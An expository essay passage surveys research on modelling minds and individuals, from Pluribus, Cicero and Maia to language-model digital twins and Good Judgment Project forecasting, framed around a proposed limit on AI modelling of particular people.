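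Across 73 such scenes, the model's estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler version, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. The researchers also tested a formula that converted the student's movements directly into ratings, without representing mental states. It did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62), and the researchers had to fit ten weights to the ratings to get that result. In a second experiment, participants worked out where hidden food carts were from the way someone searched for them. Even with 48 new weights, the movement formula reached only 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the mental-state model.

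These correlations measure agreement with observers rather than with a real mind, because the student was a triangle on a screen. They are good evidence of how people guess what others are thinking, but not of whether those guesses are right. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's path made no sense for a rational person, although real people often act irrationally.

### What she thinks he thinks

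The woman who made the large bet has a model of her opponent too. If she thinks he expects a strong hand, she has more reason to bluff, and if he realises this, he has more reason to call. Each can add another layer by considering how the other has reasoned so far. Social goals are nested in the same way, because someone who wants to help has a goal about another person's goal. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents, so that the model could infer whether one was helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill.

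Players don't have to add layers forever. In the card example, if exactly a third of her large bets are bluffs, he does equally well on average by calling and by folding. If he calls exactly half the time, she gains nothing on average by bluffing. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. He can work out his strategy from the rules and the size of the bet, without knowing anything about her.

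This ignorance means he wins less than he could if she plays badly. If 43 per cent of her large bets are bluffs, calling gains him about 29 chips on average compared with folding. An equilibrium player who still folds half the time therefore gives up about 14 chips per large bet, which he could win by modelling her play.

### Pluribus and Cicero

An AI system can do very well at poker without modelling particular opponents. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves and using no data on human play. During a hand, it searches for a better strategy than the one it computed in advance. In this search, it allows for each player to continue with Pluribus's precomputed strategy or with a version of it tilted towards folding, calling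 or raising. It also works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards. In a sense, Pluribus considers what its opponents might infer, but it treats them all as interchangeable and does not adapt to their habits.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Each professional kept the same alias so that the others could learn how he played. Pluribus did not use this information, and it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Brown and Sandholm consider that a very high win rate, but the standard error was 25 thousandths, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In another test, five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths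 per hand, with a standard error of 15.

Opponent modelling was left out for two reasons. Existing methods needed to see too many hands before they could match people at spotting weaknesses. Also, a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable. For example, someone who always plays paper to beat a habitual rock player can be beaten with scissors.

This approach fails in games where players need one another's help. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately, make non-binding promises, and then all move at the same time. Meta's researchers found that an algorithm trained only against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly among several human players, even without any talking, because it didn't play as human allies expected. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*,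 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore trained their system, Cicero, partly on 125,261 games that people had played on a public website. About 40,000 of these included conversations, and the players' identities had been removed from the data.

Cicero predicts what each of the other players will do from the board and the messages so far. It weighs both how strong a move is and how often people make such moves. It then picks the move that would benefit Cicero most from those a particular ally seems likely to make, and its language model writes a message based on that plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once.

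Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as inferring players' beliefs and intentions, but an "intent" in Cicero is a set of moves that two players will probably make. It doesn't include hopes or fears, so Cicero falls between a behavioural model and a mental-state model. Cicero counts as an individual model because it predicts one identified player from what she has said and done, although it was trained to interpret her using data from thousands of other people.

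A player can beat experts at poker without modelling each opponent individually. Success in Diplomacy required a model of how people behave. Cicero applied a general model to each player, using information about her from only a single game. Neither project measured how much a long record of one opponent would have helped. The lobbyist's case is more like Diplomacy than poker, because he needs the official to cooperate. A ban on keeping files about individuals would hardly have affected Cicero, but a ban on predicting a player's moves from her own messages would have removed much of what it used to negotiate.

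### Testing language models

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. A girl puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. Someone who says she will look in the drawer has kept her belief separate from the facts. Researchers have given many such stories to language models but disagree about what a correct answer means.

A model may answer correctly because it has learned the pattern of a familiar story. Ullman reported in 2023 that small changes to a scenario can alter how well models do. If the drawer is made of glass, the girl will see that it is empty, but a model that only recognises the type of story may still answer "the drawer". Wrong answers can be misleading too. Bloom and German argued in 2000, about human subjects, that false-belief tasks also require skills unrelated to understanding minds, so someone can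 fail for another reason, and that the tasks test only part of theory of mind. Apperly added that a person who has the concepts may not use them unprompted. This is particularly relevant to manipulation, because a model that can say what a character believes when asked may not take a user's beliefs into account when nobody asks.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tried to avoid these problems by having language models play a game against opponents whose beliefs the researchers could look up. In each round, both sides choose between two options. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins one if they differ. Some opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that has just won. Others keep an explicit estimate of what the language model will do next, and the most sophisticated opponents in the main tests also model how the other side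 learns. Because the opponents are programs, Xie and colleagues could separately measure how well a language model played, how well it predicted the opponent's next move, and how accurately it reported the opponent's belief.

These three abilities did not improve equally with training. After training on good moves, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from losing 13.5 points per 50-round match as seeker to winning 2.3 against the most sophisticated opponent it had trained on. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning played better too, but it did not learn to track what the opponent believed. Its predictions of the opponent's moves remained much worse than a guess of 50 per cent every time (a mean squared error of 0.131, against 0.052), and its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess.

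The largest model in the study, GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, was good at using information about an opponent but much worse at inferring it. When the researchers gave it the exact rules by which opponents updated their beliefs, it calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly in 96 per cent of cases. When it had only the record of past moves, the squared error of its reports of the opponent's beliefs was about twice that of a constant guess. It picked the best move in 67 per cent of decisions without being told the opponent's true beliefs, and in 96 per cent when told them. That comparison covers only 54 decisions from six matches, and the opponents were algorithms that people may not resemble. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down a prediction before moving raised its score as a hider by about 9 points a match, but did not clearly raise its score as a seeker.

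The small model's result is worrying for the proposed boundary. If a system can get better at beating an opponent while its account of the opponent's beliefs stays poor, a test for accurate belief-tracking could pass a system that is good at exploiting people by other means. The GPT-5.4 result is more encouraging because it suggests that such a system is limited by a lack of information about the particular opponent, which others could withhold.

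### Taking a perspective and getting one

People have a similar difficulty with each other. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* recommends trying honestly to see things from the other person's point of view, and most people expect this to work. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described tests of how well people understand others to 336 people, 68 per cent predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better than those given no such instruction.

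They then ran 25 experiments in which participants read emotions from faces, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers and partners. Telling participants to take the other person's perspective did not reliably improve their accuracy. In nine comparisons that involved predicting preferences and opinions, the average effect was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.20.

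The last experiment compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements, though they still had to convert the spoken answers into numbers.

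| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

If anything, imagining the partner's day made predictions worse. The average error rose significantly, from 1.46 to 1.71 points on the scale, though the drop in exact answers could be chance. Asking the partner about every statement cut the average error to 0.88. All the groups greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and those who had imagined their partner's day overestimated it the most.

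Eyal and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that, across the experiments, people who took another's perspective relied somewhat less on their own opinions, but the information they used instead was no more accurate. Couples tend to agree, so a person's own opinion is a fairly good guide to a partner's. Stereotypes can also be useful guides when they contain some truth. In the card example, the perspective-takers gave less weight to a useful starting probability without having seen a new bet. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people perceive minds, likewise concludes that perspective taking is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and recommends asking the person.

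The experiments show only that a deliberate extra effort to think about a partner's mind adds little, not that mental-state models are useless. Participants who could use any strategy they liked were presumably thinking about their partners' minds too. The experiments also suggest that a model of an individual is limited mainly by what the modeller has learned about that person. A chatbot has an advantage over the card player, who can't expect an honest answer if he asks about his opponent's hand. Users often tell a chatbot what they believe and want, and it can ask about the rest.

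## How a population model becomes a model of one person

The card player who faced a large bet started with a bluffing rate of 20 per cent, which came entirely from other players. If he keeps playing against the same woman, figures on her own bluffing will gradually replace that rate. The proposed boundary requires a point in this process where the population model becomes an individual model.

### Narrowing the class

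He can make his forecast more specific to her without watching her play, by adding conditions to the reference class. Suppose a card site has a record of one hand in this spot for each of 10,000 players. If each new fact about her (she plays at night, she is over forty, she lives in a city) rules out half of the remaining players, the class has 39 members after eight facts and about one after 13. Thirty-three such facts would single out almost anyone alive, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion.

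But each fact also leaves fewer recorded hands to count. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 players and 6.4 points with 39. When only she is left, her one recorded hand gives an estimated rate of either 0 or 100 per cent.

Choosing how many facts to use is a version of the reference class problem, the reason one prime minister had three different rates earlier. The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice, but the right class depends on what counts as reliable. A player who accepts an error of 6 or 7 points can use eight facts, while one who wants an error below 2 points can use only four.

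The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem remains if we stop defining probabilities as frequencies, because the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about the woman should govern that belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief, and that switching definitions doesn't help.

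Statisticians have rules for when to stop narrowing the class. Edward Cheng proposed one for legal cases in 2009, as a University of Kent blog explains. It uses Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. Two people who applied it to the same data would choose the same class. But the choice depends on how much data they have, because a larger dataset justifies finer distinctions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. A lender who scores a million borrowers can predict well overall without having the uniquely right class for any of them.

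No statistical threshold separates a model of a small population from a model of one person. A regulator could still set a minimum group size, which would be arbitrary but could be useful, like a speed limit.

### Partial pooling

The card player doesn't have to choose between the class and the woman, because he can combine their rates, much as the forecaster combined a narrow class of leaders with a broader one. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. If he has seen her play *n* hands and treats the group's rate as worth *m* hands, his estimate is

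(*n* × her rate + *m* × the group's rate) / (*n* + *m*)

Suppose he sees her cards after every hand, which real players don't, and gives the group's 20 per cent bluffing rate as much weight as 20 observed hands, four of them bluffs. After she bluffs in six of ten hands, he estimates her rate at (4 + 6)/(20 + 10), or 33 per cent. After 60 bluffs in 100 hands, his estimate is (4 + 60)/(20 + 100), or 53 per cent.

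| Hands seen | Bluffs | Weight on her own record | Estimate of her bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 20 | 12 | 1/2 | 40% |
| 100 | 60 | 5/6 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 50/51 | 59% |

The weight on her record is *n*/(*n* + 20). The first hand raises it from zero to about 5 per cent, and each later hand raises it by less than the one before, so it never jumps. He uses the same formula throughout, though he has a pure population model with no hands and an almost pure individual model with 1,000. The estimates greatly affect his play. If he uses them in place of the 20 per cent in the earlier calculation, the chance that a large bet is a bluff rises from 43 per cent to 60 per cent after ten hands and 77 per cent after a hundred.

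The figure of 20 hands depends on how much players in the population differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation *σ* around an average of *p*, the group's rate counts for as much as about *p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*² − 1 observed hands. A standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points gives 20. If it were 4 points, the group's rate would count for as much as 99 hands, and six bluffs in ten would raise the estimate only to 24 per cent. He therefore uses the population both to set the starting rate and to decide how quickly to move away from it, so knowing the population better helps him read her.

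Some population data can't support a model of one person. Totals don't show how much individuals differ, and neither does the card site's single hand from each player. Measuring those differences requires several hands from the same player, although the player can be anonymous.

### What her record leaves out

From a hundred hands, he can estimate how often she bluffs without knowing why she does it or what she believes. Suppose a friend tells her that her opponent has started to call every large bet. She now has a good reason to stop bluffing, but his estimate would still be 53 per cent, and 50 hands without a bluff would lower it only to 38 per cent. A player who modelled her beliefs could predict the change as soon as he learned what the friend had told her.

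Partial pooling also works for mental states. The lobbyist can start with what most officials fear and adjust towards what this official has revealed about herself. Whether a model describes behaviour or mental states, pooling moves it along one row of the four-cell table, from many people to one, but does not turn a model of behaviour into a model of minds. This makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary between groups and individuals, though a sharper one between behaviour and mental states may still be possible.

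### From a chess rating to a chess player

Chess players leave long records of their decisions, so researchers can measure how much a model improves when it moves from a group to one player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network based on the design of the chess program AlphaZero. Maia predicts the move a human will make, which is often not the best one. Its makers trained separate versions for players at several ratings, which measure playing strength. Predictions were less accurate for players above 1900, the highest rating they trained for, but the 1900 version was still 5 percentage points more accurate than the best chess engines they tested. Letting Maia search ahead, as chess engines do, tended to make its predictions worse.

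*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) extended this to individual players by continuing Maia's training on a single player's games. The personalised models were on average 4 to 5 per cent more accurate than the rating-level model that best predicted each player. They were more accurate on both good and bad moves.

Later versions connect the two kinds of model more directly. Maia-2 is one network for all skill levels, and it receives the player's level as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes how Maia4All extends these embeddings from skill levels to individuals. The network can then imitate a typical player of a given strength or one particular player, depending mainly on which list it receives. According to *Amadeus* (2026), which reviews this work, Maia4All needs far fewer games from each person because it starts from a prototype.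 This resembles partial pooling, since the model first treats a new player as typical and then adjusts to that player as it gets more games.

*Amadeus* also mentions research showing that players can be identified from their moves alone. A model could therefore learn about individuals even from a dataset with names removed, such as the Diplomacy games used to train Cicero.

In chess, going from a model of a group to a model of one player is a small technical step and improves predictions only slightly. The position and the player's strength seem to account for most of what a model can predict about a move. Even Maia-3, the latest in the series, correctly predicts only 57.1 per cent of human moves.

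### Predicting average reactions

Language models have made predictions about both groups and individuals on a much wider range of subjects. The best-known test for groups is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference in average response between, for example, people who read a message and people who didn't. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in each experiment, and the effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters.

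*Nature* published a later version of the study in July 2026, with data on more than 119,000 people. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that the researchers gave GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, and profiles of invented participants. The profiles included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by about a factor of two, as human forecasters also did. It was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments.

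Doubling every predicted effect would leave a correlation of 0.85 unchanged, because correlation ignores scale. The exaggeration would mislead a health department deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but it matters less to someone who only wants to rank messages. Hewitt and colleagues also tested the method on harmful messages, and the procedure doesn't depend on whether a message is honest.

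Other tests give similar results. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effect sizes at 0.89, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the earlier GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, which are effects that depend on something else, such as a second condition or who the participant is. So GPT-4 was better at predicting average effects than at predicting when effects would vary.

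Developers can also make a population model without collecting data on individuals. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no interviews or individual training records. On questions held back from surveys it had trained on, about 4.5 of every 100 predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The error was 5.1 for a demographic statistical model and 5.6 for the national figure, which comes this close because most groups answer much like everyone else in their country. On new questions, the simulator's error was 4.7, compared with 3.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model that had seen a few examples.

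None of this requires telling people apart. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations. If half the participants read it, whether someone read it explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in individual responses. A model could therefore predict the average effect perfectly and still provide almost no information about why one reader supports the policy and another opposes it.

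In a 2026 study that TechRadar describes in *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, researchers had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from the manual that psychiatrists use for diagnosis and one from an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then predicted the average answer to each question before 600 people took the questionnaires. Its predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one. But the answers to the astrological questionnaire were less consistent with one another, which suggests that this questionnaire was worse at measuring any real trait.

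### Simulating particular people

The most detailed study of individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). It began with two-hour interviews, in which an AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and views on society. The participants also took surveys, played economic games for real money and joined five experiments. The researchers put information about each person into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person would. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

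The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The researchers held back each person's answers to the test questions and excluded questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
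| Claude with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, with the interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers. This is much better than the results for life outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, but an attitude today is probably easier to predict than an eviction years later. Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, scored 72.6 per cent using demographics and other survey answers, about the same as Claude. They were trained on other participants' answers to the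 target questions, which Claude had not seen.

News coverage of the 2024 results often gave a higher figure, 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers. On that scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone in the new data scores about 75 per cent (59.3/79.5). The 85 per cent figure therefore makes the agents sound more closely matched to each person than they were.

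The interviews helped less in the economic games, where participants made decisions with money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how people act on those values when incentives change.

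*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of tests with more discouraging results. It studies *digital twins*, which are language models that imitate real individuals using information about them. In 19 new studies, 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions answered new ones. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and responded to the same new questions, which covered 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to applying for a job.

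| What GPT-4.1 received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629. The difference in accuracy between twins given the 500 answers and twins given only 14 demographic facts could easily be chance. But the 500 answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point out, but the full twins show which person feels less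 in control, which could be enough for someone choosing which of two officials to lobby.

Peng and colleagues interpret the weak results as poor pooling. In their account, the language model starts with a general estimate of how people answer, as the card player starts with 20 per cent, and the twin's personal record should move it away from that estimate but moved it too little. The twins' answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they were modelled on (0.252), and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

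That interpretation is plausible, but good pooling could produce the same pattern. A well-made estimate should stay near the group average when the person's record contains little information about the new question, and a personality test score may be a very weak predictor of whether someone will share a particular article. To show that a model pools badly, researchers need to know how well the record could have predicted the answer.

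Park and colleagues used decision trees to show that the other survey answers contained a good deal of information about the target questions. They also repeated the comparison with a generic simulation. When Claude had only demographics, its answers matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent. When it had the interview and surveys, they matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent. This is some evidence that a language model's answers can move away from the average person's when it has useful information.

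### Familiar questions and new situations

Several differences between the two projects could explain the gap in their results. Park and colleagues used a newer model and counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues measured distance on a scale. Newer models may not be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found modest performance at best. The General Social Survey questions are about established attitudes, while many of the questions for the twins involved new material. Park and colleagues also estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

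The Chinese news site Huxiu describes a smaller study in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). Researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing, then tested how well language models predicted their current beliefs and their reactions to new hypothetical situations. The highest accuracy was 77.6 per cent for current beliefs and 68.6 per cent for new situations. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time.

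The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8 to 63.1 per cent. Longer interviews didn't always help more, and accuracy for one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 61.8 to 59.0 per cent as the number of interview rounds increased. On healthcare, when GPT-4o detected a change in someone's view, it got the direction right 88.9 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted whether the view would change only 49.4 per cent of the time. That is a serious limitation for a would-be manipulator, who needs to know whether a message will change a particular person's mind at all. But the study had only 54 participants, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

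Social media reactions were hard to predict as well. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports on a study of 27 language models and 1,511 Serbian adults, who said how they would react to 56 simulated posts. On average the models' predictions matched people's answers 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing the most common response would have scored 79.3. More detailed profiles of the participants made little difference. In a second test, limited to likes and dislikes, the best models reached a balanced accuracy of about 65.5 per cent, where 50 is chance. The predictions contained some information about individuals, but much less than the raw percentages suggest.

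### Using one system for both

The same trained model can make both kinds of prediction. In *Centaur* (2024), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a large collection of people's decisions in psychology experiments, to try to build a general model of human choice. The resulting model, also called Centaur, can predict choices by people whose data it did not train on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts about whether such success shows that the model works like a human mind. In the terms of the four-cell table, accurate predictions of behaviour don't show that a system has a mental-state model.

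Centaur's general knowledge of human choices did not make it especially good at imitating individuals either. When Peng and colleagues used it to build their digital twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest that the reason may be the older Llama model it is built on or the unfamiliar format of the questions.

Data about individuals can also improve forecasts about groups. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, their strongest model's predictions were 36 per cent more aligned with the distribution of real responses. A developer who wants only population forecasts may therefore have a reason to train on individual records, even though the European simulator worked without them.

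However, adding up simulated individuals does not reliably produce an accurate population. The averages of Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes them about as informative as a survey of ten people. A language model can give every twin the same bias, which doesn't cancel out in the average. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that twins made by Verasight, a polling company with a commercial interest in real respondents, came within about 2 percentage points of real polls on presidential approval and voting intentions, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) covers twins built with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shows that the two models came within 5 points of the real survey on different questions.

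Anyone assessing an AI system would therefore have to test its forecasts for a population separately from its predictions of individuals. Good population forecasts are weak evidence that a system can predict individuals, and a system that imitates individuals plausibly may still forecast the population badly. But a low score for individuals can reflect too little information about them as much as a lack of skill. Park and colleagues used the same model for their generic and individual simulations and changed only the prompt. When they randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining text, equivalent to 24 minutes of conversation, kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics.

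## What superforecasters do

The most detailed evidence on how the best forecasters work comes from the Good Judgment Project, which produced the original superforecasters. Its organisers taught volunteers to count comparable cases, but also to find out what powerful people want. A restriction on modelling individuals could therefore hinder such forecasters more than if they worked from base rates alone.

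### The project and its scores

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in the IARPA tournament. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and asked them for probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most of the questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

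IARPA measured accuracy with the original *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a forecaster gives to each possible outcome. It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. Someone who is 80 per cent sure each time, and right 80 per cent of the time, averages 0.32. Someone who is 93 per cent sure, and right 93 per cent of the time, averages 0.13. The best volunteer in the second year scored 0.14. The project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

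Each year Tetlock and Mellers moved the new superforecasters into special teams. About 70 per cent kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

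Tetlock's advice, as Kokotajlo summarises it, is to break a question into parts, start from the *outside view* (how often such things happen) and then adjust cautiously using the *inside view* (the details of this case). The forecaster should also look for other people's estimates and combine everything at the end. This follows the earlier procedure of counting and then adjusting, and a model of a particular leader would again be used in the adjustment.

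Tetlock also warns that forecasters can think about minds when they should be thinking about something else. Forecasters in one tournament had to predict whether tests on the body of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find polonium. The answer depends somewhat on Israel's intentions, but also on what a laboratory can detect years after a death. Forecasters may be tempted to consider only whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him.

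### CHAMPS KNOW

The project gave some volunteers a training course that took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the course changed over the four years. In the first year, one version taught mostly statistical habits, such as using comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging several estimates and watching for common biases. In the third year, the organisers added some political science, and the course became known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. CHAMPS covers reasoning about probability, and KNOW covers reasoning about politics.

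K is the instruction to know the power players and their preferences. In a later summary of the guidelines, it becomes describing influential individuals and how they will use their influence. Following K means modelling individuals, including their mental states, since preferences are mental states. The course therefore recommended methods from both sides of the proposed boundary. N, which covers the norms and protocols of institutions, is closer to behavioural modelling, because a forecaster can often apply a constitution's rules without considering what anyone wants.

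O stands for "other perspectives". Chang and colleagues describe it as seeking out other political perspectives, and the later summary describes it as catching blind spots, such as revolutions and new technologies. A trainee could follow either instruction by reading a commentator he disagrees with, so O probably wasn't advice to see the world as an adversary does, though the name suggests it. The results for O are therefore weak evidence about whether modelling minds is useful.

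In every year, the trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the untrained ones, by 6 to 12 per cent. Volunteers were assigned to the training at random, so the difference is good evidence that the course worked.

It is harder to tell which parts of the statistical course worked. In the first year, Chang and colleagues also tested a course on building scenarios, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the statistical course, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Comparison classes were central to the statistical course but not to the scenario course. So people can apparently become better forecasters by thinking harder about causes, at least if they start with little training.

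The randomised results don't show that KNOW added anything either. Training improved scores by 12 per cent in the second year, before the organisers added KNOW, and by 6 and 7 per cent in the two years after. But the questions, many of the volunteers and the rest of the course had changed too, so the drop is weak evidence against KNOW.

### Scores for each principle

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues looked at each of the ten principles separately. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. They ticked at least one box on 4,627 of their 6,714 explanations, and often more than one.

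| Principle | Times ticked | Mean Brier score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes | 580 | 0.17 | <0.001 |
| **H**unt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **A**djust and update forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| **M**athematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| **P**ost-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 | 0.002 |
| **S**elect the right questions, or level of effort | 330 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
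| **K**now the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| **N**orms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| **O**ther perspectives | 531 | 0.63 | <0.001 |
| **W**ildcards, accidents and black swans | 400 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Forecasts that used comparison classes had by far the best score, and this was the only principle significantly linked to greater accuracy. Post-mortems and other perspectives were significantly linked to lower accuracy. Forecasters invoked power players more than two and a half times as often as comparison classes, but doing so had no significant link to accuracy. Their average score in those cases was 0.36, almost the same as for explanations with no principle ticked (0.37) and better than the untrained group's (0.49). Chang and colleagues also set aside post-mortems and other perspectives and tested the remaining principles in two groups,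 statistical and political. They found a link to better scores only for the statistical group.

These data can't support the conclusion that forecasters should count cases and stop thinking about leaders, because nobody assigned the principles at random, and forecasters chose both their questions and their labels. Chang and colleagues think post-mortems did badly because people write them after a forecast has gone wrong. Kokotajlo similarly wonders whether comparison classes did well because questions with a good comparison class are easier. For example, forecasters can look up how often a stock index has fallen by a tenth in six months. They are more likely to think about power players when there are few past cases and the outcome depends on a few people, and those questions may be hard for everyone.

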